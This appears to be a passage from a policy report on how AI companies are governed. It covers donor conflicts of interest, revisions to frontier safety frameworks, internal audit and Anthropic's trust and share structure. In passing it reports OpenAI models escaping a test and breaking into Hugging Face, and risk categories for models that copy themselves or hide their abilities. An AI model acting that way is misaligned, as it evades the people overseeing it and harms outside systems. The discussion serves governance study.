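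Most of the grants the OpenAI Foundation has announced have little to do with corporate governance. They include $100 million for life sciences, $250 million for research on the economic effects of AI, and $50 million for 163 community nonprofits, which the foundation's *Supporting Communities* (2026) lists by name. Its resilience grants are the closest to governance. In June, Wojciech Zaremba wrote in *Resilience in the age of AI* that the foundation was finalizing more than $130 million of these grants and would share them soon, but by November 1 it had not published a list, according to Manifund. Zaremba wants independent institutions to evaluate whether models are safe, but neither he nor Taylor proposes funding work on how AI companies are owned or directed.

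The foundation has a conflict of interest. Its wealth is OpenAI stock, so a 1% fall in OpenAI's value would cost it about $1.7 billion, more than it pledged to give away in the year. It also appoints OpenAI's directors, so a grantee studying OpenAI's board would be studying people its funder chose. Several people running the foundation came from the company. Zaremba co-founded OpenAI, and Anna Makanju, who leads the foundation's work with civil society, was a vice president there.

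### What Anthropic's founders and staff have promised

Anthropic's seven co-founders have pledged to give away 80% of their equity in the company. That 80% was worth $112 billion at the price of Anthropic's November 2026 public offering. *'Voluntary, revocable'* (Canelakes, 2026) reports that the company's filing describes the pledges as "voluntary, revocable expressions" of intent. They are not legally binding, and the founders have not settled the timing, amounts or recipients. The founders also cannot sell most of their shares for up to a year after the offering. Even if they keep the pledge in full, they will retain about $28 billion between them at the offering price, so they will still have a large personal stake in Anthropic's success.

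Employees may give sooner. About half take part in a donation program in which the company adds up to three shares for each one pledged. Canelakes cites an estimate that they have pledged about $23 billion in stock, which would draw another $53 billion from the company. Many cannot sell or give away most of their shares until spring 2027. Much of the money may then sit in donor-advised funds, which give donors an immediate tax deduction but set no deadline for passing the money to a working charity. The company has also put 5% of its shares, worth about $74 billion in late November, into a Public Benefit Fund, but has announced no timetable for payouts.

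None of this money is set aside for AI governance. KSL's *Anthropic's record IPO raises hopes for a charitable windfall* describes how groups working on global poverty and animal welfare are also preparing for it. Even a small share could exceed everything donors now spend on the governance of AI companies.

### Whether governance groups should take the money

One argument for accepting AI companies' money is that they create the risks and ought to pay for the scrutiny, much as a polluter pays for inspections. Zaremba similarly points to electricity, which became safe partly thanks to independent testing bodies such as Underwriters Laboratories. A second large source of money would also make governance groups less dependent on Coefficient. And if the groups most willing to question AI companies refuse the money, it will go to less willing groups.

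Donors from AI companies also know the subject, so someone who has worked on safety at Anthropic may recognize a useful proposal that a foundation with no technical staff would reject. Once a gift is irrevocable, the donor has no legal control over the recipient's conclusions.

Even a funder that never interferes with anyone's conclusions can shape a field by choosing which questions to fund. In *OpenAI's quiet co-founder steps out*, Heath (2026) interviewed Zaremba and took the word "resilience" to imply that AI's advance is inevitable and that society must withstand it. "There is no way to align fire," Zaremba said. A funder with that outlook will naturally pay for better defenses against engineered diseases, which are worth having, but is less likely to pay for research into when a board should halt development.

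Recipients also have a reason to censor themselves. Grants of a year or two have to be renewed, and a group with salaries to pay will hesitate to recommend that its main donor lose control of a company. This self-censorship is hard to detect because outsiders can't see the reports a group chose not to write. Critics can also use the funding to dismiss what the group does publish, and the company can cite its support for the group as proof that it welcomes oversight.

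Company stock is also an unreliable basis for a budget. Four days after Anthropic's shares began trading, the fund, the employees' pledges and the company's match had together lost about $12 billion in value. A governance group that relied on such gifts would have the most money when AI companies were booming and might have to lay off staff in a crash, when struggling companies have the strongest motive to cut corners.

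The objections are stronger for governance work than for most other causes. Taking Anthropic money gives people little reason to doubt that a malaria charity's bed nets work, but an assessment of Anthropic's board can directly affect the donor's wealth and power. Because skilled people are scarcer than money, a group that judges particular companies loses little by refusing money from those companies, their controlling foundations and their major shareholders. The case for accepting such money is stronger for general training, where the donor has less to gain from any one result.

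### Safeguards and their limits

In a pooled fund, several donors contribute and someone else chooses the grantees. Frontier Model Forum's *Announcement of New AI Safety Fund Grantees* describes a fund of more than $10 million from philanthropists and from Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI, which founded the forum as an industry body. An outside organization, the Meridian Institute, ran the fund at first. Pooling protects grantees if one company dislikes their work. It protects them less if the work would inconvenience all four companies, and a proposal for stronger outside control of AI companies may well do that.

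Astralis is stricter and accepts no money from major AI companies or their employees for its pooled fund. The fund has well over a dozen donors, none of them dominant. Astralis expected it to reach about $100 million in 2026, so a funder can refuse this money without staying small. Astralis is also exploring work on company oversight, so it may suit governance groups better than most of the larger funders.

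Publication rights protect finished research from censorship. When OpenAI committed $2 million in November 2026 to a research network on AI and children, the terms left the research teams in control of their conclusions and required them to publish negative or inconclusive findings, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI pledges $2 million for research on AI and child safety* (2026). Every governance grant from an AI company should have at least these terms, though they still let the company choose which questions to fund and whether to renew the grant.

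Donors who own shares in AI companies can reduce their conflict of interest by giving up the shares. Dustin Moskovitz and Cari Tuna, the couple who fund most of Coefficient's work, held a stake in Anthropic because Moskovitz was an early investor. In 2025 they moved it into a nonprofit so that they would not profit from it. Coefficient now invests in some AI companies itself, and by default it donates the equity to the Against Malaria Foundation. It says this keeps its funding of AI policy independent of any financial interest in the companies affected. Personal ties are harder to give up in such a small field. Coefficient's chief executive, Alexander Berger, disclosed in the 2025 letter that his wife had joined the staff of MATS, a Coefficient grantee.

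A group can also limit how much of its budget comes from one source. With a 10% limit, an organization of Forethought's size could take about $410,000 a year from a single donor, enough for one post and part of another. The limit has to apply to the combined donations of everyone whose fortune depends on the same company. Otherwise each of Anthropic's seven founders could give 10%, and the group would get 70% of its income from Anthropic stock without breaking its rule.

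## Research that becomes company policy and law

Frontier safety frameworks are the clearest case of outside research changing how AI companies run themselves. A framework is a developer's published policy on which dangerous capabilities it tests for and what it does when it finds them. No developer had one at the start of 2023. Large developers now need one to comply with the law in California and the European Union, and New York will require one from January 2027. But companies have repeatedly rewritten their frameworks and removed some of the strongest promises.

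### From a proposal to three companies

ARC Evals, a small nonprofit that tested AI models for dangerous abilities and is now called METR, came up with the idea of "responsible scaling policies", which consist of if-then rules. A developer names a dangerous capability, such as giving a novice real help in making a biological weapon, and tests its models for it. If a model has the capability, the developer must put certain safeguards in place before it continues training or releases the model. People who disagree about whether the danger will ever arrive can still accept the rule, because developers have to do little until then.

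Anthropic published the first such policy in September 2023. It introduced "AI Safety Levels" (ASLs), sets of safeguards against misuse and theft that grew stricter as models became more capable. The company described the first few levels in detail and, as Anthropic (2026) explained, intentionally left the higher ones largely undefined. Anthropic hoped that rivals would copy the policy and that legislators would eventually draw on it.

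OpenAI published the first version of its Preparedness Framework in December 2023, and Google DeepMind published its Frontier Safety Framework in May 2024. Anthropic credits its own policy with encouraging both. OpenAI states in its *Frontier Governance Framework*, which it wrote to comply with the new laws, that its approach draws on METR's proposal, though company rules can rarely be traced so clearly to governance research.

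OpenAI and Google DeepMind would probably have published safety policies even without the research, because the British government had asked leading developers to do so before the first AI safety summit, which it hosted in November 2023. But the research most likely changed what they published. They might otherwise have issued more lists of principles, with no tests and no consequences for failing a test.

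The research was also cheap for its reach. If the proposal had taken ten specialists two years, which is probably an overestimate, it would have cost about $6.3 million at Forethought's rate per staff position.

### Governments set a deadline

At the Seoul AI summit in May 2024, thirteen more developers, including Amazon, Meta, Microsoft and xAI, agreed to publish safety frameworks before the next summit in February 2025. *A Frontier AI Risk Management Framework* (Campos, Papadatos and colleagues, 2025) lists them with the three that already had one, sixteen in all. *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* (Williams and Freund, March 2026) counts only twelve companies with such frameworks, so by that count at least four of the sixteen still had none a year after the deadline.

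The summit added a deadline and a public list of companies. Microsoft would probably have followed its competitors eventually, but Naver, a South Korean internet company, had much less reason to copy a policy written in San Francisco until its own government hosted a summit on the subject.

### Legislators copied the format

The European Union's AI Act imposes duties on developers of the most capable general-purpose models, and its Code of Practice, published in July 2025, gives them a way to show that they comply. Developers who sign the code must have a safety framework. OpenAI's compliance document covers the risks of cyberattacks, weapons of mass destruction, harmful manipulation, and loss of control over a model.

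California's SB 53 took effect in January 2026. It requires large developers to write, publish and follow a framework, and to publish their reasons for any material change within 30 days. It also requires them to report serious incidents and protects whistleblowers. New York's RAISE Act applies to developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue. They will have 72 hours to report a critical safety incident and will face fines of up to $1 million for a first violation, according to The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (2026).

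Williams and Freund describe the companies' frameworks as a foundation for all three sets of rules. Some regulation would probably have come without the frameworks. European legislators had been working on the AI Act since 2021, and in 2024 California's legislature passed a stricter bill, SB 1047, which the governor vetoed. But the frameworks gave the drafters working examples, and companies could hardly object that a law was impossible to follow when they had already voluntarily published much the same thing.

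These laws mostly govern process. A company must set thresholds and explain how it will respond to them, but it largely chooses the thresholds and safeguards itself. The laws' effect therefore depends on whether companies keep their frameworks strong.

### Anthropic's promise to pause

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025) still described the policy as a public commitment not to train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm without safeguards that kept the risk acceptable. Most readers took this as a promise to pause if the safeguards were not ready. Version 3.0 removed the commitment in February 2026, after 29 months.

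The policy did change Anthropic's conduct in the meantime. To meet its ASL-3 standard, the company built classifiers, programs that detect and block requests for help with chemical and biological weapons. It put the full standard into effect in May 2025. Anthropic reports that some competitors have since built similar classifiers.

Smaller revisions had already loosened the policy. In October 2024 Anthropic disclosed that it had finished a round of tests three days after its three-month deadline, and it extended the interval to six months, saying that rushing made the tests worse. In March 2025 it dropped a commitment to define the tests for each safety level by the time it built models at the level below. In May 2025, the month it first applied ASL-3 safeguards, it narrowed the ASL-3 security standard, which no longer required the company to stop sophisticated insiders from stealing a model.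 Anthropic argued that the few employees capable of such a theft added little to the risk.

Anthropic gave several reasons for the larger rewrite in 2026. It said that its tests could not show clearly whether a model had crossed a threshold, and that governments had acted slowly. It also said that no single company could provide some of the safeguards future models would need, citing a report in which RAND, a research institute, judged the highest level of security against theft "currently not possible". Above all, it argued that if it paused while others continued, the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace. Williams and Freund describe another reason, that the old policy gave Anthropic an incentive to deny that a model had crossed a threshold, because admitting it could trigger expensive safeguards or a pause.

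The new policy separates what Anthropic will do alone from what it recommends for the whole industry. Protection against theft by hostile states, for example, is now only a recommendation. In an appendix to its *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), Anthropic still promises to delay a "highly capable" model until it can make a strong case for safety, but only while it has a clear lead over its competitors. If all competitors with such models have strong safeguards, it promises to delay until it matches them. A model counts as highly capable if, roughly, it could replace Anthropic's whole research staff or double the pace of AI progress.

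Earlier versions of Anthropic's policy also had an escape clause. The 2023 version let Anthropic loosen its restrictions in an "extreme emergency", such as a reckless rival about to cause a global catastrophe. The 2024 version widened this to cover any rival on track to pass a threshold without equivalent safeguards. Williams and Freund, who had doubted that Anthropic would ever pause, conclude that the commitment to pause was always conditional but that Anthropic let people believe otherwise.

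Anthropic dropped a safety commitment as it came close to binding. On February 10, 2026, the company said its newest model, Claude Opus 4.6, had not crossed a threshold for automating AI research, but that this was becoming hard to rule out. Crossing it would have required Anthropic to publish a case that it had dealt with the risk of a model pursuing its own goals. Two weeks later, version 3.0 of the policy replaced that threshold with a higher one and removed the requirement. Anthropic said openly that it was restructuring the policy before it reached the higher levels.

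Anthropic added some new duties in exchange. Every three to six months, it now publishes a Risk Report that assesses the overall danger from its models, including some it uses only internally, and explains why it went ahead with them. It also publishes a list of safety goals and grades its own progress. In April 2026 it gave the Long-Term Benefit Trust the power to request an outside review of a Risk Report and to approve the reviewers. Since July, however, the company has had to share the unredacted reports with at least 200 employees, whereas previously all staff with regular clearance could read them.

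Williams and Freund first disliked the rewrite but later accepted it, mainly because they prefer an honest policy to a promise the company would break. That is a fair defense of Anthropic's candor. But Anthropic can release a model even if it concludes in the accompanying Risk Report that the danger is too high, and it still controls most of the reporting.

### Revisions at OpenAI and Google DeepMind

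OpenAI had promised not to release any model above "medium" risk. In April 2025 it said it would consider releasing "high"-risk models with suitable safeguards, and even a "critical"-risk model if a rival had already released a similar one, according to Fortune (2025). Axios' *OpenAI updates its system for evaluating AI risks* (2025) notes that it also stopped testing specifically for persuasive ability, where recent models had already reached medium risk. It planned to deal with persuasion through its terms of service and by monitoring how people used its models. But it added categories for models that could copy themselves or hide their abilities. OpenAI's *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025) presents the changes as a sharper focus on the most important risks, with stronger requirements for safeguards.

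So far, the law has restored persuasion as a risk category without restoring the test for it. OpenAI includes harmful manipulation in its compliance document, but calls its approach exploratory, sets no risk levels for it and prefers monitoring after release to testing beforehand.

The framework faced its most serious challenge in August 2026, when OpenAI announced that it could not rule out critical cyberattack capabilities in Astra, an unreleased model. Weeks earlier, other OpenAI models had escaped from a test and broken into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Free Press Journal's *OpenAI To Rewrite Preparedness Framework, Pauses Frontier RL Training* reports that the company paused one kind of training for two weeks, kept its largest planned training run on hold, and suspended many research projects until they could meet a tougher security standard. *OpenAI is rewriting its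 safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (Constantin, 2026) puts the computing overhead of the new monitoring at about 20%.

On September 1, OpenAI decided that Astra met the threshold. In *Path to Astra*, it called Astra its first "critical" model and said that the designation required stronger safeguards. According to OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026), by November the company was also using safety cases, which are structured arguments that a system is safe enough, and had held back another model, GPT-6.1 Astra, to allow more time for safety work.

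This is the best evidence that a framework can restrain a company even when that hurts its business. OpenAI had defined the threshold before it had a commercial reason to avoid it, and later announced that a valuable model had crossed it. It is unclear how much the framework contributed, though, because the break-in alone would have put OpenAI under heavy pressure to slow down. OpenAI also said in August that it was rewriting the Preparedness Framework as its models reached the thresholds, and the rewrite could strengthen or relax the rules.

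Rules also need people to apply them. The 2023 version of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework gave the technical work to a dedicated Preparedness team. The Financial Times reported that the company disbanded this team in July 2026. OpenAI disputes the report and says the team still exists (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI preparedness team*).

Google DeepMind's revisions look more like additions. In September 2025 it added a threshold for harmful manipulation, five months after OpenAI stopped testing for persuasion. Google DeepMind (2025) also described how it decides whether a risk is acceptable, and narrowed its definitions of "critical capability levels" to reserve the strictest treatment for the worst threats. In April 2026 it added "tracked capability levels" in some areas. However, the narrower definitions may have weakened the policy by reducing the number of models that trigger the strictest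 rules.

### Who checks inside the company

A company that evaluates its own safety framework needs someone inside who can contradict the people running it. Banks and many other large companies divide risk management into three "lines of defense". An AI developer could use the same division when deciding whether a model's safeguards against biological misuse are good enough for release.

The first line is the manager responsible for that risk, who makes sure the safeguards are built and tested and takes part in the release decision. The second line, a chief risk officer with a central risk team, challenges the manager's evidence and prepares information for senior executives and the board, but does not make the decision. Campos and colleagues insist on this separation because a person who has to meet a launch date will find it hard to judge the risk impartially.

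The third line is internal audit, which had no part in building the safeguards or advising on them, and checks whether the first two lines did their work. It can investigate any process in the company and reports to the board's audit committee, so the executives it examines cannot easily suppress its findings. Directors can then ask, for example, why a failed test did not stop a release or why nobody told them about the failure.

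In *How frontier AI companies could implement an internal audit function*, Gomez, Buick and colleagues (2025) describe what an internal audit unit would do at an AI company. They distinguish three subjects for an audit and assess what each would involve.

| Subject | Example of a check | Cost | Delay to releases | How fast findings go out of date |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Models | Whether tests for dangerous capabilities are valid | High | High | Fast |
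| Surrounding systems | Whether logs and access controls would catch a theft | Medium | Medium | Moderately fast |
| Governance | Whether warnings reach the board and someone can stop a release | Low | Low | Slowly |

Auditors would need policies and organization charts, internal reports, interviews with staff, incident records and, for some checks, the code and logs. More access would improve their findings but also increase the risk of a leak. Gomez and colleagues suggest giving different auditors different levels of access, setting time limits, and having them read the most sensitive material in a secure room. They favor an in-house chief audit executive who brings in outside specialists.

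No leading developer has publicly adopted either paper's design in full. The EU Code requires signatories to make someone responsible for checking their risk management and to report the results to the board or an equivalent body, but it does not require an internal audit unit. OpenAI's compliance document provides for legal and compliance reviews and a yearly assessment of the framework, and it has the Safety and Security Committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board oversee major changes. It does not mention an internal audit unit.

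At Anthropic, a Responsible Scaling Officer approves decisions to develop or release models, oversees the policy's implementation and receives reports of violations. Campos and colleagues would separate these jobs. Anthropic partly offsets the overlap by letting staff report to at least one executive outside the officer's chain of command, letting a board member receive complaints about the officer, and having an outside reviewer check about once a year whether the company followed its procedures. The outside review covers some of what internal audit does, although a yearly reviewer learns less than a permanent unit.

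Campos and colleagues also want developers to state how much risk they will accept, as aviation regulators do when they allow less than one catastrophic failure per billion flight hours. A developer would then link each test result to a required safeguard. In their invented example, a model that scores 60% on a hacking test needs a certain level of security to keep the yearly chance of $500 million in damage below 1%. OpenAI's compliance document uses much of the vocabulary of risk management, including risk tiers and procedures for accepting the risk that remains, but it gives no probabilities.

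Stock exchange rules may do more to spread internal audit than either paper. The New York Stock Exchange requires its listed companies to have an internal audit unit, and most large listed companies have one. But the unit may spend its time on accounts and ordinary compliance unless the board adds catastrophic risk to its yearly plan. A board member or adviser could propose this addition, and the company would not need to create a new body.

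### Why companies adopted some ideas and not others

*Towards best practices in AGI safety and governance* (Schuett et al., 2023) surveyed experts from AI companies, universities and civil society on what AGI developers should do. Of the 92 experts asked, 51 replied, and on average they agreed with each of the survey's 50 statements. Ninety-eight percent agreed that developers should assess risks before release, test for dangerous capabilities, let third parties audit their models, restrict harmful uses, and have "red teams" attack the models to find weaknesses.

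Leading developers now do most of these things, but several had already begun. OpenAI, for example, used red teams and let ARC Evals test GPT-4 before releasing it in March 2023. The experts may have been endorsing existing good practice as much as predicting what companies would adopt. On average, they also agreed that developers should have an internal audit team and should pause work on sufficiently dangerous models. Companies have not adopted internal audit teams, and Anthropic has withdrawn its general promise to pause.

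Broad agreement in the survey is better evidence that a proposal is respectable than that anyone will adopt it. The survey covered what companies should do, but not what they would give up to do it, and an employee who agrees with a statement does not commit an employer to it. The authors also chose whom to invite, and 41 of those people did not reply. Still, an executive who wants to introduce a practice can cite the agreement to colleagues, and a legislator can cite it against a company that calls the practice extreme.

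Cost does not fully explain the difference either. Gomez and colleagues rate governance audits as the cheapest kind and model audits as the most expensive, yet developers pay for outside tests of their models, while there is little sign that anyone audits their governance. Model tests fit the work companies already do, since their engineers test every model anyway and the results help them improve the product. A governance audit mainly gives a chief executive information about their own decisions.

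Companies are more likely to keep promises that cost them less. Anthropic said it could meet the ASL-3 standard alone at reasonable cost, and it has kept those protections. It withdrew the commitments that might have required a pause or security beyond its means. A rule that could become very expensive therefore needs more than goodwill to last, such as a law or a person outside management who can enforce it.

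Companies are also more likely to adopt a policy when they have a text to copy. Many modeled their frameworks on Anthropic's policy, which gave them a starting draft and evidence for their lawyers that a competitor had accepted similar terms. The prospect of regulation helps too, because a company that expects a regulator to demand a document will want to write it early and may hope that its version becomes the standard. Internal audit now has a detailed design, and the EU Code provides an opening for it, but no leading AI company has set up such a unit for catastrophic risk and published its charter. Persuading one company to do so may be more useful than writing another paper on the subject.

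### Cooperation between competitors

Anthropic withdrew its promise to pause because it could not count on rivals to do the same. The leading developers could try to solve this by agreeing on common safeguards, but US antitrust law bans agreements between competitors that unreasonably restrain trade. A joint promise to delay new models would restrict supply, much as a cartel does, and courts may not accept a good motive as a defense. Sharing test methods or warnings about attacks is less risky because each company still decides what to sell and when.

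In *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence*, Ball (2025) warns that AI developers could break antitrust law by sharing safety research directly with each other, and concludes that they need a government or private body as an intermediary. Ball proposes that governments authorize private organizations to certify developers' safety practices. Developers that chose to take part would gain protection from some lawsuits over their customers' misuse of AI. The same organizations could also pass safety information between companies.

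Companies can also make commitments that need no agreement with rivals. Anthropic promises a significant effort to match any rival's safeguard that works better and costs about the same. If several developers adopted that rule, an improvement at one would spread to the others. The rule works badly if every company waits for another to improve its safeguards first. It also depends on knowing what rivals do, and Anthropic admits it will often lack the information to tell whether its commitments tied to competitors apply. Published audits would therefore make such promises more useful.

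Companies will probably need government help for anything closer to a joint pause. They can ask the US Justice Department in advance whether it would challenge a particular plan, or ask Congress for an antitrust exemption. In *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II* (October 2026), OpenAI called for collective action by the leading developers, together with government measures to control the pace of development, and promised detailed proposals later. Lawyers outside the companies could now draft a narrow exemption that would let developers agree on safety conditions for a release without letting them fix prices or shut out new competitors.

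### Whether voluntary frameworks delay regulation

Critics argue that voluntary frameworks make regulation look unnecessary. Anthropic's experience gives this some support. The company had hoped that its thresholds would prompt governments to act, but it wrote in February 2026 that safety had yet to gain real traction at the federal level. Anthropic blames a political shift toward competitiveness and growth. That may well be right, but neither the critics' explanation nor Anthropic's is easy to test.

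Supporters reply that the frameworks supplied the template for regulation. The European Union, California and New York all adopted rules of this kind within about two and a half years of Anthropic's first policy, so the frameworks did not prevent regulation there, though they may have weakened it. Legislators who copied the format also copied its main defect, which is that each company chooses most of its own limits. SB 1047, the stricter California bill, might have failed regardless, so it is hard to say whether the template replaced better rules or led to rules where there would have been none.

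Companies have also begun to separate their legal duties from their voluntary promises. OpenAI wrote its Frontier Governance Framework for regulators, while its Preparedness Framework covers practices that may go further than the law requires. Anthropic likewise has a Frontier Compliance Framework separate from its Responsible Scaling Policy. SB 53 requires developers to follow the frameworks they publish under that law. A promise made only in a voluntary document is probably harder to enforce, and the company can withdraw it more easily.

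The next useful piece of research may therefore be a short legal text. It could set minimum contents for the compliance document, such as a stated limit on acceptable risk and a provision for an internal auditor who reports to the board. It could also require a developer to wait several months after announcing a weaker threshold before adopting it, so that the developer could not relax a threshold just as a model was about to cross it.

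## Designing who controls an AI company

A company's safety framework lasts only as long as the people who control the company want to keep it. The company's charter and the terms of its shares determine who those people are, and both are much harder to change than a policy. Outside lawyers and researchers can help draft these documents for new companies and look for weaknesses in existing ones.

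### Why the founding is the cheapest time

The founders of a new company own most of its shares, so they can agree on unusual terms among themselves. Later investors can accept those terms or decline to invest. Once they have invested, a change that weakens their control usually needs their consent, and they will want something in return.

Anthropic wrote the first version of its Long-Term Benefit Trust, then called the "Long-Term Benefit Committee", into the documents for its first large funding round in 2021. The committee did not have to elect a director until 2023, and Anthropic used the time to look for flaws in the design and choose the committee's members. When the trust replaced the committee in 2023, the company also created a board seat for its newer investors.

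Five outside advisers did much of the legal work: John Morley of Yale Law School; David Berger and Amy Simmerman of the law firm Wilson Sonsini; and Noah Feldman and Seth Berman, of Harvard Law School and the firm Ethical Compass Advisors. That is a small group for a structure that now governs a company worth more than $1 trillion. But Anthropic's founders already wanted to limit their investors' power, so the advisers did not have to persuade them. The difference the advisers made was to the quality of the design. Repeating their success would require finding founders who want such limits, at a company that will later become important.

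A founding choice can also bind a company that later regrets it. OpenAI began as a nonprofit regulated by Delaware and California, so it could not simply discard its nonprofit board when it wanted to raise money like an ordinary business.

### How the trust works

The beneficiaries of an ordinary trust, such as grandchildren who will inherit money, can sue trustees who misuse it. Anthropic's trust is a "purpose trust", which Delaware law allows to serve an aim instead of particular people. Its aim matches the public benefit in Anthropic's charter. The company has reworded that benefit once, replacing the 2021 charter's "cultural, social and technological improvement of humanity" with humanity's long-term benefit (Willison 2026).

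Humanity cannot sue the trustees of Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust, so someone else must be able to hold them to their purpose. *Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust*, by Morley, Berger and Simmerman, says that the company can sue, as can groups of stockholders who have held a large enough stake for long enough. This protects Anthropic against trustees who pursue a private cause, but it does little against trustees who neglect the public to please investors, because only those who had gained from the neglect would be able to sue.

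The trust has places for five trustees, who serve one-year terms and choose their own successors after consulting Anthropic's directors and chief executive. They can ask the company for information, but it may refuse in order to protect customers' secrets or avoid a clearly unreasonable expense. They also receive advance notice of some major corporate changes.

The trust's right to elect directors comes from its special stock, called Class T. Anthropic phased this right in, from one of five seats to two and then three, partly so that it could correct mistakes before the trust had a majority. Under the 2024 charter, the trust was due to gain the right to a third seat in November of that year. The trust was slow to use its rights. It was due to elect its first director in the fall of 2023, but Anthropic did not announce the choice until May 2024. The company did not announce a majority of trust-appointed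 directors until April 2026. One of them resigned the next month, and Kingston, a business ethics professor who follows the trust, then counted three trust-elected directors out of six. The right to elect a director has little effect while the seat is empty, and a deadline for filling vacancies would have been an easy term to add.

### The charge that the trust is powerless

The stockholders also have what Anthropic calls a failsafe. A large enough supermajority of them can change the trust and its powers without the trustees' consent. Anthropic did not say in 2023 how large the supermajority had to be.

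AI Lab Watch's *Maybe Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust is powerless*, also posted on the Effective Altruism Forum in 2024, mainly criticized that omission. A few investors, perhaps Amazon and Google, might hold enough votes to reach the threshold. They might never need to use those votes, because trustees who knew that investors could abolish the trust would avoid provoking them. The post argued that Anthropic could easily publish the trust agreement, and that its failure to do so suggested the terms were weak.

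Some readers objected to the word "powerless". One pointed out that legal and political limits on a power do not abolish it, and thought it very unlikely that a simple majority of investors could overrule the trust. Another suggested that Anthropic might be hiding strong terms because they could frighten investors who had just watched OpenAI's board fire its chief executive. The company gave no official reply, but an employee told the author to expect more information about Anthropic's governance.

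AI Lab Watch then requested the charter from the State of Delaware and published the thresholds in *Anthropic's Certificate of Incorporation*. Until November 2025, changing the trust's rights required either 75% of all the votes or separate majorities of three groups: the founders, the Series A investors from the first large round, and the other investors with voting preferred stock. After that, the first option required 85% of all the votes, and the second required 75% of the founders' votes, 75% of the other investors' votes and 50% of the Series A investors' votes.

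Three-quarters of the board also had to approve such a change to the charter. On a board of five, that means four directors, so at least two of the three chosen by the trust would have had to agree. This requirement is a real protection, but the trust agreement itself remained unpublished, and the author still worried about what it let stockholders do. Morley and colleagues wrote that the charter and the trust agreement follow the same amendment procedures, which makes a hidden weaker threshold less likely.

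Anthropic was meanwhile reassuring investors by stressing the limits on the trust's power, which also worried critics. A spokesperson told TheWrap for its 2023 article *After OpenAI’s Chaos, Anthropic Has An Opportunity* that the trust could not remove the chief executive or any other employee. TIME's *How Anthropic Designed Itself to Avoid OpenAI’s Mistakes* reports that when investors and clients asked whether OpenAI's crisis could happen at Anthropic, the company's general counsel said it couldn't.

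### What changed before the public offering

On November 18, 2026, Anthropic (2026) priced its initial public offering of 980 million shares at $83 each, for a total of about $81 billion. In the preceding months, it had reorganized its stock into five classes.

| Class | Main holders | Votes | Share of profits |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | Public investors and founders | One per share, together 49.9% on general matters | Yes |
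| F | Founder LLC, the seven co-founders' company | 50.1% on general matters | No |
| T | Long-Term Benefit Trust | Elects and removes certain directors | No |
| E | Employees other than the founders | Limited matters only | No |
| N | Strategic partners and the Public Benefit Fund | Almost none | Yes |

The founders' control far exceeds their stake. Financial Express' *Anthropic IPO* lists about 1.7 billion Class A shares for the seven of them, roughly a tenth of the company. This count includes options and some shares that Dario Amodei, the chief executive, only votes on others' behalf. The Class F share gives the founders 50.1% of the votes on ordinary shareholder matters, and issuing more Class A stock does not dilute this. Each founder has one vote on how to use the Class F share, so any four of them can decide those matters.

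The board now has seven seats. Boston 25 News' *Anthropic promises to pursue humanity's benefit* explains that the trust elects only three directors by itself, although Anthropic's prospectus says it elects a majority. The trust also nominates a fourth, but it needs the consent of the board's nominating committee, which the founders are likely to control, to appoint or remove that director. The other three are elected by a general shareholder vote, which the founders decide. The trust used to have the right to fill three of five seats alone, and it can now fill three of seven alone and shares the decision on one more.

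In a New York Times article that also ran in The Irish Times as *After Anthropic’s public debut, will questions be asked about its unique structure?* (2026), Harvard law professor Jesse Fried said the changes "watered down" the trust's authority but did not fundamentally alter the company's governance. That seems fair if the trustees and founders agree, but the fourth seat could decide a serious dispute between them. If the 2024 rule requiring approval from three-quarters of the board still applied, some of the trust's directors probably voted for the change.

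Control of the failsafe also appears to have changed. In *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, the blogger thezvi concludes from the prospectus that the founders and employees together can overrule the trust. Employees would vote through Class E shares, which they hold almost entirely in proportion to the stock they have pledged to charity. These donors may care more about Anthropic's mission than Google or Amazon do, but their chosen charities lose money if a safety decision lowers the share price.

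### Who could dismiss the chief executive

Dismissing Dario Amodei would take a majority of the board, which is four votes if every seat is full. If the trustees wanted to dismiss him and the founders did not, the trustees could replace their own three directors with people who agree, though that takes time. The founders elect three other directors, including Dario Amodei and his sister Daniela, Anthropic's president, who chairs the board. The outcome would then depend on the remaining director, whom the trust and the nominating committee chose together. That director may be fairly independent, since neither side can remove them alone.

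If the shared seat were vacant, the board could split three to three and the motion would fail. The nominating committee might keep the seat vacant by rejecting the trust's candidates. Daniela Amodei can sit on that committee because the trust's power to elect most directors makes Anthropic a "controlled company" under the rules of Nasdaq, its stock exchange. KSL reports that this status exempts Anthropic from having an independent nominating committee. Although the trust was meant to check the founders, its power to elect directors has given them a way to choose who fills the deciding seat.

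The founders cannot easily dismiss a chief executive by themselves either. Four of them could use the Class F share to vote Dario Amodei off the board, but he would remain chief executive until a majority of directors removed him.

OpenAI's chief executive is more exposed. The foundation's board can replace every director of the business. Investors cannot remove the foundation's directors, according to *AI Corporate Governance and Ben & Jerry's Risk* (Fried and Reiter, 2026). All but one of those directors also sit on the board of the business, so a majority of them could probably act in a single meeting. The foundation can also use its Safety and Security Committee to block the business's actions on safety and security, a power that Anthropic's trust lacks. But Fried doubts that the arrangement will stay as it is. He told Fortune (2026) that OpenAI may ask the state attorneys general to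 modify their 2025 agreement if the structure hurts its valuation in a public offering.

SpaceX, which owns the AI developer xAI, has a more familiar structure. Elon Musk is chief executive and has dominant voting control, so the directors who could dismiss him depend on his votes. This lets a founder who takes safety seriously act quickly, but it also means that nobody can stop a founder who doesn't. Anthropic's structure spreads power among seven people, who could at least outvote one another. The Straits Times' *Anthropic leaders to control AI lab via ‘Founder LLC’* notes that the seven have stayed together since leaving OpenAI in 2020. That makes a split look unlikely, although OpenAI's founders also worked together before they split.

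### When the founders' share lapses

A founder can lose membership of Founder LLC by quitting, dying, selling too many shares or being removed for cause. Once only two founders or their successors remain, the Class F share starts to lapse and a transition begins. The employees' Class E shares expire with the Class F share.

Class A shareholders would then fill the seats that the founders now control. The board would split into three groups with three-year terms, so only about a third of the directors would face election each year. Even an investor who bought most of the Class A stock would need more than one annual election to win all of those seats, and would still not control the trust's seats. The founders would also no longer have votes to protect a friendly nominating committee, so the trust would probably gain real control of its fourth seat.

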